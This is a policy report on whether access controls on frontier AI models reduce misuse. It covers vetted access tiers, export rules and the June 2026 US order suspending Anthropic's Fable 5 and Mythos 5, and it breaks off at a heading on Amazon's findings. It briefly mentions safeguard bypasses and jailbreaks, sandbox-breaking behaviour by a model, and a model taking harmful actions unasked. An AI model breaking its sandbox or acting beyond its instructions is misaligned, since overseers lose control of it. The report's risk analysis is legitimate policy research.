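# Whether Access Controls on Advanced AI Models Reduce the Exposure They Target

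## What are access controls on AI models, and what are they meant to prevent?

An access control on an AI model is a rule about who may obtain the model or use it. Anyone with an account can use most of the language models that companies sell. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, run other programs and carry out long research tasks with little help. But since early 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their strongest models, or the most dangerous abilities of those models, to customers they have vetted. Governments have begun to set such rules too. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

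Access controls are meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. A model that finds security holes in software will find them for an attacker as readily as for the software's owner. But the controls also keep out people with good reasons to use the model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warned that rules that are too loose could let dangerous abilities spread, while rules that are too tight could delay safety research and concentrate power.

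### How people reach a model

Most people use AI models through a chat service on a website or app. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back. In both cases the model stays on machines run by the developer or a cloud company working with it. The alternative is to download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. A closed model is available only through a service, while an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change.

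*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a closed model can do after release: monitor how customers use it, limit their usage, close accounts, update the protections, or withdraw the model. Once somebody has copied the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Whoever holds the copy can also remove the model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The altered version can then be shared online, and no developer can recall it.

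Toh and Jain acknowledge the benefits of open weights, which let people run a model privately, adapt it to languages that companies neglect, and audit it without asking permission. But a government or developer that wants to control who uses a model has to act before the weights are published. Afterwards, a law may still forbid some uses, but nobody controls who can get the model.

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, but does not necessarily do so. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it introduced a requirement to keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' cloud platforms. It wanted the records because some attacks show up only across many requests that each look harmless alone.

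### Who decides, and who is left out

The oldest kind of control on a language model is staged release, in which a developer publishes progressively larger models and watches what happens after each release. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it first released only a much smaller version (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it published a version with 345 million weights and shared the larger ones with selected partners in AI and security. OpenAI alone made these decisions, and for some months only the partners had access to the larger versions.

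OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, including its weights, nine months after first announcing it. By then other groups had released larger models. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although a partner institute had shown that extremists could tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence doesn't show that the delay worked, because there would also have been little misuse if the model had never been very dangerous, and OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat. The case does show a limit of staged release, which is that a developer who ends by publishing the weights only postpones access and then permanently gives up control.

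Service-only access is the most common control today and the loosest. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Fable 5 on its own sites and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It sets the terms and turns away few people at the outset, but it does not give any customer a copy of the model's weights.

A trusted access program is a narrower control, in which the developer offers a more capable or less restricted model to users who pass some check and leaves the ordinary version to everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of this kind in February 2026, based on identity and trust, with an invitation-only tier for security teams that needed more permissive models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive variant for vetted users,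 and planned to enroll thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Here too the developer decides who gets access, and the program leaves out people who fail the check, never hear of the program or cannot prove who they are.

Some bans depend on where a customer is or who owns it. Anthropic's terms have for some time excluded certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept using its models through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to any organization majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in an excluded region, wherever the organization operates. Other bans apply to individuals based on their nationality. The American order of June 2026 did this, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

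Governments may also ask to see a model before the public does. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary preview of the most capable models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models are covered, and contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office has published legal powers to request information and test models. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, at the end of June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to its strongest models and the protections around them. During such a review, only the developer and the reviewing government have access to the model, so even allied governments are excluded.

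Only governments can impose the last kind of access control, export rules on model weights. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to its Federal Register abstract, placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, and a company needed a license to send their weights to any other country. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the strongest published one, presumably because a foreign buyer could already download something better. Commerce believed that no existing model met the criteria yet.

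GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditors of the US Congress, recounts that in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, Commerce told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission document also puts new limits on the computing power that data centers abroad may provide to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported. These limits apply to the means of building and running models but not to the models themselves. In the June 2026 order, by contrast, Commerce asserted that merely giving someone access to a model is an export, a position the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called novel.

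In most of these arrangements, a private company decides who gets access and how much of its reasoning to publish. RUSI objects that nobody has settled who should set the access tiers, what published criteria they should use, or what recourse people have if they are denied access.

### The harms these rules target

Cyberattacks are the first concern in almost every announcement of access controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the top level in the company's framework for dangerous abilities and one it had never before assigned to a model. OpenAI found that, with the right tools, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The concern is partly about skill and partly about cost, because anyone with a customer account may soon be able to carry out attacks that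 used to require a rare expert.

The second target of access controls is biological misuse. Anthropic already blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and with Fable 5 it began blocking most requests in biology and chemistry. One of its reasons was a test on the viruses that doctors use to carry gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and Anthropic's newest model did better than specialized protein models although it had no training for the task. The result suggests a risk but is not alarming, because Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the easiest viral trait to predict, and many steps lie between such a prediction and a weapon.

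Developers and governments also want to keep strong models from rival states. Anthropic gave two reasons for its ownership rule. First, it argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, so a commercial customer may end up serving the military. Second, a customer can train a competing model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of Claude's abilities. Distillation doesn't require stealing the model's weights, only asking it a large number of ordinary-looking questions.

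The last target is the stock of unnoticed flaws in widely used software, which stay hidden for less time once a model can find them by the thousand. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the limited release of the model Claude Mythos Preview to companies and foundations that maintain important software. It gives an example from FFmpeg, a video-processing program that countless others use. The model found a mistake in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Restricting access in such a case is meant to let people who can repair a flaw learn of it before people who would exploit it.

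In this report, "exposure" means the expected harm from a given source that a control is meant to lower. Criminals who use a model to carry out attacks are one source, and a rival army using the same model is another. A control may greatly reduce exposure to the first and do nothing about the second. OpenAI's account of Astra adds the danger that the model itself takes harmful actions nobody asked for, which no control on customers addresses directly.

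### Access controls and safeguards

Access controls limit who may use a model, while safeguards limit what the model will do for anyone who uses it. Some safeguards consist of training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read the conversation and stop the main model from answering when something looks dangerous.

Anthropic's two models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show the difference clearly because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security organizations with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a program to give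 selected biologists the model without its biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards in place. What a person can do with the model thus depends on two settings, and Anthropic can change either without retraining the model.

An access control fails when it admits the wrong person or turns away the right one, while a safeguard fails when it blocks a harmless request or lets a dangerous one through because someone has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its protections. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers overcautious, so that a prompt that got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. The company reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model.

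The strength of the safeguards is harder to judge. In Anthropic's own tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to bypass them. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying in a program that paid for successful attacks and found no universal jailbreak, while the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first trial. About a week before the launch, when Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

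OpenAI argued in February that safeguards alone are not enough because the words of a request often do not reveal its purpose. A careful programmer and a thief with someone else's code might both type "Find vulnerabilities in my code." A classifier that reads only the request must either refuse both or help both. Knowing who is asking can help tell them apart. Axios described OpenAI's April plans as a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

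Developers now mix the two. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that business customers outside the vetted group can use Mythos 5, but only inside a security product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. The pairing of open and restricted versions has continued in later releases. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to all and Mythos 5.2 to organizations that apply and qualify. The article also reports that Fable's classifiers now block about 55% fewer requests than in the previous version. Anthropic says this has not weakened them.

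### The question, and the events of 2026

Whether a rule about who may use a model reduces the harm it targets, compared with having no rule, depends largely on whether the provider can tell its customers apart and on what the people it excludes can find elsewhere. Knowing that the model has a dangerous ability, or that the rule is strict, is not enough to tell. Even where exclusion fails, delay may help if defenders use the time. Some harms never involve a customer account, and a restriction that keeps attackers out may also keep out independent testers who would have found the model's faults.

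Most of the evidence comes from a few months of 2026:

- April 7: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gives it to a group of partners and more than 40 other organizations.
- April 14: OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users.
- June 2: The White House issues Executive Order 14409.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few security organizations.
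- June 12: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all customers.
- June 26 to July 1: The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations, then lifts the order, and Fable 5 comes back worldwide.
- September 3: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to the public and limits its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.
- October 6: Anthropic opens a verification program for security professionals with three levels of access.
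- November 16: The Commerce Department rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access to advanced chips.
- December: The November rule is in force while Commerce takes public comments on it, until January 19, 2027.

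## How could one tell whether a restriction reduces exposure?

A restriction reduces exposure if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it. Investigators can, at least in principle, count the incidents that follow a restriction, but they have to estimate how many would have happened if the model had stayed on open sale. Most people who attempt this in AI policy use the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools.

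### Marginal risk

The idea became common in AI policy through the debate over open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much deliberate misuse open-weight models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They proposed that an analyst take six steps: identify the threat and who poses it, estimate how much of that harm already happens, describe existing defenses, look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the answer. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

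Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two trial analyses. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a model tuned on one person's pictures let an amateur do what had once taken skill with Photoshop. The first judgment assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but is much harder to make now that Claude Mythos Preview has found flaws that years of automated testing had missed. Estimates of marginal risk can therefore become outdated quickly.

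Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a restricted release is safer than an open one. Users can sometimes break the safeguards on closed models too, so an analyst has to examine how well the restriction works. The analyst can therefore use the same comparison to test an access control on a closed model.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took up the idea in its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA considered the risks of open weights in particular, apart from the risks of AI in general. On that basis, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2024), it concluded that the government should not restrict open weights. Its advice, which the Benton Institute reproduces, was to keep measuring how long open models take to match the abilities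 of the leading closed ones, and to consider restrictions if the evidence called for them. That lag matters as much as anything else in judging a restriction.

Others have since tried to put numbers on marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes attack scenarios ranging from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. For each, it estimates the harm if every attacker uses AI fully and subtracts the harm if nobody makes significant use of it. The starting figures come from historical frequencies, incident reports and the judgment of specialists, according to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). This is careful work, but much of it is still expert guessing. Most evaluations still do not compare a model systematically with what is available elsewhere, according to the *Frontier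 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### Small steps that add up

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose criminals would cause two incidents a year with no AI, four with the models already on sale, and ten with a new model. The new model adds eight incidents a year compared with no AI, or six compared with the models already on sale. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

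It also matters whether the difference is measured as a percentage or as a number of incidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A restriction that halves a tiny risk may be worth less than one that slightly reduces a large risk.

The main objection to marginal risk is that its baseline can move. If every developer compares its new model with the most dangerous one already available, each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search rather than with every other available model, because some widely distributed models already lack sufficient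 safeguards and can do significant harm.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. The conditions included that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can check such conditions from outside. They also find the practice odd compared with other industries, since an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor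 had more passenger deaths.

OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that standard a moving target and reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

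A reader's reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical race between three developers to build a superintelligent AI. If any of them succeeded, the chance of disaster would be high. The overall chance of catastrophe was 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third added less than three percentage points. Any of the three could truthfully have claimed to add that little.

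The objection is a good argument against using marginal risk to decide how much total risk is acceptable. It is weaker against using marginal risk to measure what a restriction achieves, because people who lose access to one model still have the others. An analyst measuring that effect should count those other models, including the poorly protected ones, but should also ask who could have restricted them.

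### A formula for the reduction

For each group of people whom a restriction is meant to exclude, four quantities determine how much harm it prevents:

- L is leakage, the share of the group that gets access anyway.
- M is the harm per year the group would cause with the model, in addition to every other tool it has.
- S is the harm per year the group would cause with the best substitute.
- T is the time in years until the substitute catches up or the restriction ends, whichever comes first.

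The harm prevented in that group is

(1 − L) × (M − S) × T

The net benefit is the sum of the benefits across the groups minus D, the harm caused by defenders losing access too. For example, a hospital's security team might be unable to use the model to find a flaw that an attacker then finds by other means.

In an invented example, criminals would cause 10 incidents a year with free use of a new model and 4 a year with the best alternative. A quarter of them get past the restriction, and the alternative catches up after six months. That gap is realistic, since Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models over the best open-weight ones at about six months. Over that period, unrestricted access to the model would have added (10 − 4) × 0.5 = 3 incidents. The restriction stops three quarters of the criminals, so it prevents 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 incidents. If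 the defenders it excludes suffer one extra incident in the meantime, the net gain falls to 1.25, and if they suffer three, the restriction does more harm than good.

The table changes one feature of the example at a time, leaving out the cost to defenders. All its numbers are invented too.

| Case | L | M | S | T (years) | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 25% | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
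| The substitute is just as good | 25% | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone gets in anyway | 100% | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The excluded group causes none of the harm | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The substitute does more harm | 25% | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

If any factor in the multiplication is zero, the benefit is zero. A provider that checks identities perfectly achieves nothing if the people it turns away can download an equally capable model the same day. Even a provider with the only model of its kind achieves nothing if the danger comes from people it has approved, or from thieves who never open an account.

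The last row is less obvious. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives push people towards channels that nobody monitors. Criminals who switch to a downloaded model, for example, no longer risk losing an account. Gomes cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people getting round rules, but neither shows that total harm rose as a result, so the negative row is a possibility to check for rather than assume.

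Even an equal substitute does not guarantee a result of exactly zero. Williams and colleagues list conditions for one dangerous model to stand in for another. Attackers must know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily, and using both together must give them no extra help. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Where these conditions fail, a restriction can be more effective than benchmark scores suggest, because benchmarks measure what the substitute can do, while S depends on what criminals manage to do with it.

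The formula assumes the gap stays constant until the day it closes. If the substitute improved steadily over the six months, the restriction in the example would prevent only about half as many incidents. The formula also assumes that people who get past the restriction are no more dangerous than those it stops, but determined and well-funded attackers are probably better at getting in. If the quarter who get past it would have caused 60% of the harm, the restriction prevents 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 incidents instead of 2.25.

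A more serious complication is that someone may be able to restrict the substitute too. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and the next best alternative is much weaker. If only one company restricts its model, criminals use the other and the formula gives zero. If both do, it gives the original 2.25. Each company can therefore show correctly that its own restriction would be useless, although a joint restriction would not be. Google DeepMind acknowledges this in its framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, saying that certain protections lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. One should apply the formula to a joint restriction as well as to a single company's before deciding that restricting is pointless.

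### Why direct evidence is scarce

Nobody has reliable figures for L, M, S or T, and a restriction's effect is hard to detect from incident counts because serious incidents are rare and chance can hide it. In the invented example, one would expect 5 incidents in six months with open access and 2.75 with the restriction. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, there is about a 26% chance of three or fewer with open access, and about a 14% chance of five or more with the restriction. A count of four would be weak evidence either way.

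It is especially hard to tell whether a restriction prevents catastrophes, because they are rare. Suppose a biological attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and a restriction halves it. The chance of a decade without an attack would be about 90% with no restriction and about 95% with one, so a quiet decade would be likely either way. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that the lack of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence that they are safe. Likewise, the quiet period after OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 does not prove that the restriction worked.

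There is usually no control group, because a provider that restricts a model normally does so for all its customers on the same day. Comparing exposure before and after the restriction is a poor substitute, because the model is often new, with no earlier period of open access.

The US government also classifies its threshold for previewing models, and outsiders who do not know which models or customers a rule covers cannot work out whom it has excluded. Even the provider has trouble measuring leakage, because the cases that matter are the ones it failed to notice. Attacks are not labeled with the model that helped. Kapoor and colleagues noted that looking for software flaws with a closed model is not necessarily misuse, so even with complete records of what customers typed, someone would still have to separate the attackers from the professionals.

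Finally, restrictions tend to coincide with other changes. Anthropic's June 2026 release introduced restricted access, new classifiers and closer monitoring together. If attacks using the company's models had fallen that summer, any of the three could have been the cause, as could an unrelated improvement in defenses.

### A restriction that researchers could measure

Drug policy has the same difficulties, and economists have occasionally overcome them. Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Banning these chemicals would take medicine away from people who need it, but governments can restrict who sells them and to whom. This makes the policy a reasonable comparison for access controls on AI.

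In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two ephedrine suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine nationwide, and a law that took effect in August tightened control over products whose only active ingredient was ephedrine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used data from California to study what happened next. Because the shock was sudden and very large, and its date and cause were known, they could look for a break in each trend at a particular moment instead of trying to explain a gradual drift.

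After the crackdown, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The crackdown's value therefore depends on whether the exposure one had in mind was the medical harm or the crime that many people blamed on the drug.

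The price returned to its original level within four months, while purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests approached their earlier levels within eighteen months. Someone who followed only the price would have thought the effect was over while hospital admissions were still below their earlier level.

Judging whether a restriction reduces exposure requires a comparison. *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2012) plots the national prices of heroin and cocaine alongside that of methamphetamine. Neither moved similarly in 1995, so a general change in the drug trade or in policing is unlikely to explain that year's spike in the price of methamphetamine. The data come from law enforcement purchases and seizures, and economists dispute how well these represent the market, but such a large jump in the price of one drug and not the others is hard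 to explain by bad sampling.

The price recovered because the 1995 rules left out pseudoephedrine tablets, which producers began using in place of ephedrine. In 1994 investigators had identified ephedrine as the raw material in 79% of the laboratories they seized and pseudoephedrine in only 2%. By 1996 pseudoephedrine was the main ingredient in almost half. Cunningham and Finlay estimate that the national price was back to normal after six months. When the government extended its controls to pseudoephedrine in 1997, the effect on prices was smaller but lasted about a year.

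A weakness of the 1995 study is that it relies mainly on a comparison over time. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) uses a better design to study a later set of laws. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines, limiting quantities and usually asking buyers for identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare the change in states that had just passed a law with the change over the same months in states that had not yet passed one. Anything that affected the whole country would show up in both groups.

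They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. But they found no rise in price, and no significant change in consumption as measured by drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Users apparently got the drug from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. Closing laboratories was still useful, because they are dangerous and polluting, but the laws did not reduce exposure to the drug. The number of closed laboratories therefore did not show whether exposure had fallen, and neither does the number of accounts an AI developer has closed or applicants it has turned away.

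The comparison has limits. Drug producers need new chemicals for every batch and took months to rebuild their supply, whereas a person who downloads an open-weight model can keep it permanently. A substitute for a restricted AI model could therefore become available much more suddenly than pseudoephedrine did. Dobkin and colleagues also caution that the 1995 shock was among the largest of its kind in any developed country, and that a milder restriction may mostly deter the least addicted users. The AI equivalent would be a rule that deters casual misusers but barely inconveniences professionals.

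A developer could still borrow several methods from these studies. It could introduce a restriction in different places at different dates, record when substitutes appeared, and track a kind of attack that the model does not help with, as Cunningham and Finlay tracked heroin and cocaine. The American order of June 2026 was sudden and had an exact date, the features that made 1995 so useful to study. But Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which left no users with access to compare with those who lost it.

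## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models change?

The June 12 order kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for nineteen days. Public evidence suggests this did little to limit attackers, because models still on sale had the ability that alarmed officials. The order did push Anthropic to tighten a safeguard and work more closely with the US government, and other developers learned what the government could do to them.

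### Nineteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

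Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. Digital Today reports three calls with about six senior officials, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

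Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Under its main terms, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick granted no exemption for Fable 5. For several days, some organizations could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while nobody could use Fable 5. The difference makes some sense because the government knew who the users of Mythos 5 would be.

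Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

### Whom the order covered, and on what grounds

Lutnick's letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Under export law, foreign persons are companies incorporated abroad and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A German engineer in California with a green card could in principle have kept using Fable 5, while a German colleague on a work visa could not.

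The order also covered Anthropic's staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that this might keep the models from some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, privately tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public rule or comment period. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never sent one this broad. The National Law Review pointed out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. BIS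 head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS demand a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a strange basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown, in an analysis republished by Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a license requirement that applied to every foreign person, whatever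 their country or purpose.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 runs on servers, and its users never receive a copy. Commerce therefore had to treat use of the model as an export, which is the weakest part of its legal case.

If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users receive no such release, because they get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

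BIS's past opinions also favor this reading. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt.

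Commerce could reply that access to a model can give away the model through distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories distill its models. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read. A skilled person can slowly work back from object code to something like the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release. The order also covered people who asked only one question, which is far too few for distillation.

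Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the exports are the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might fit. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention any kind of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, which is a factual claim the two sides disagreed about.

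On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Even a company that knew every account holder's nationality would have had trouble complying, because many requests do not come from a person who has logged in. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points to internal tools, customer services and autonomous agents that call the model through an API. If a bank builds Fable 5 into its staff software, Anthropic sees requests from the bank, so the bank would have to work out which employees and contractors were foreign persons and block their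 requests to the model, including those sent automatically on their behalf.

Reddie notes that switching the models off may also have served a political purpose. It made the order far more visible than blocking some foreign accounts would have. But Anthropic had only a few hours and faced criminal penalties for mistakes, so it had good reason not to try to sort out which users to block.

Under the June 26 exemption, Commerce approved organizations by name and allowed access for all their employees, including foreign nationals, so nobody had to check passports. The government had taken two weeks to reach a rule that a company could follow, and that rule no longer depended on nationality.

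The shutdown was also stricter than the order. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, so the people newly excluded by the order were mostly in allied countries or were foreigners living in the United States. A Chinese intelligence officer with a borrowed American account would have broken Anthropic's rules before June 12 and the order afterwards, and Anthropic might not have noticed in either case. Switching off the models stopped any such officer, but it also stopped all of Anthropic's American customers. The written order did not cover those customers, although officials had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether.

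### What Amazon found

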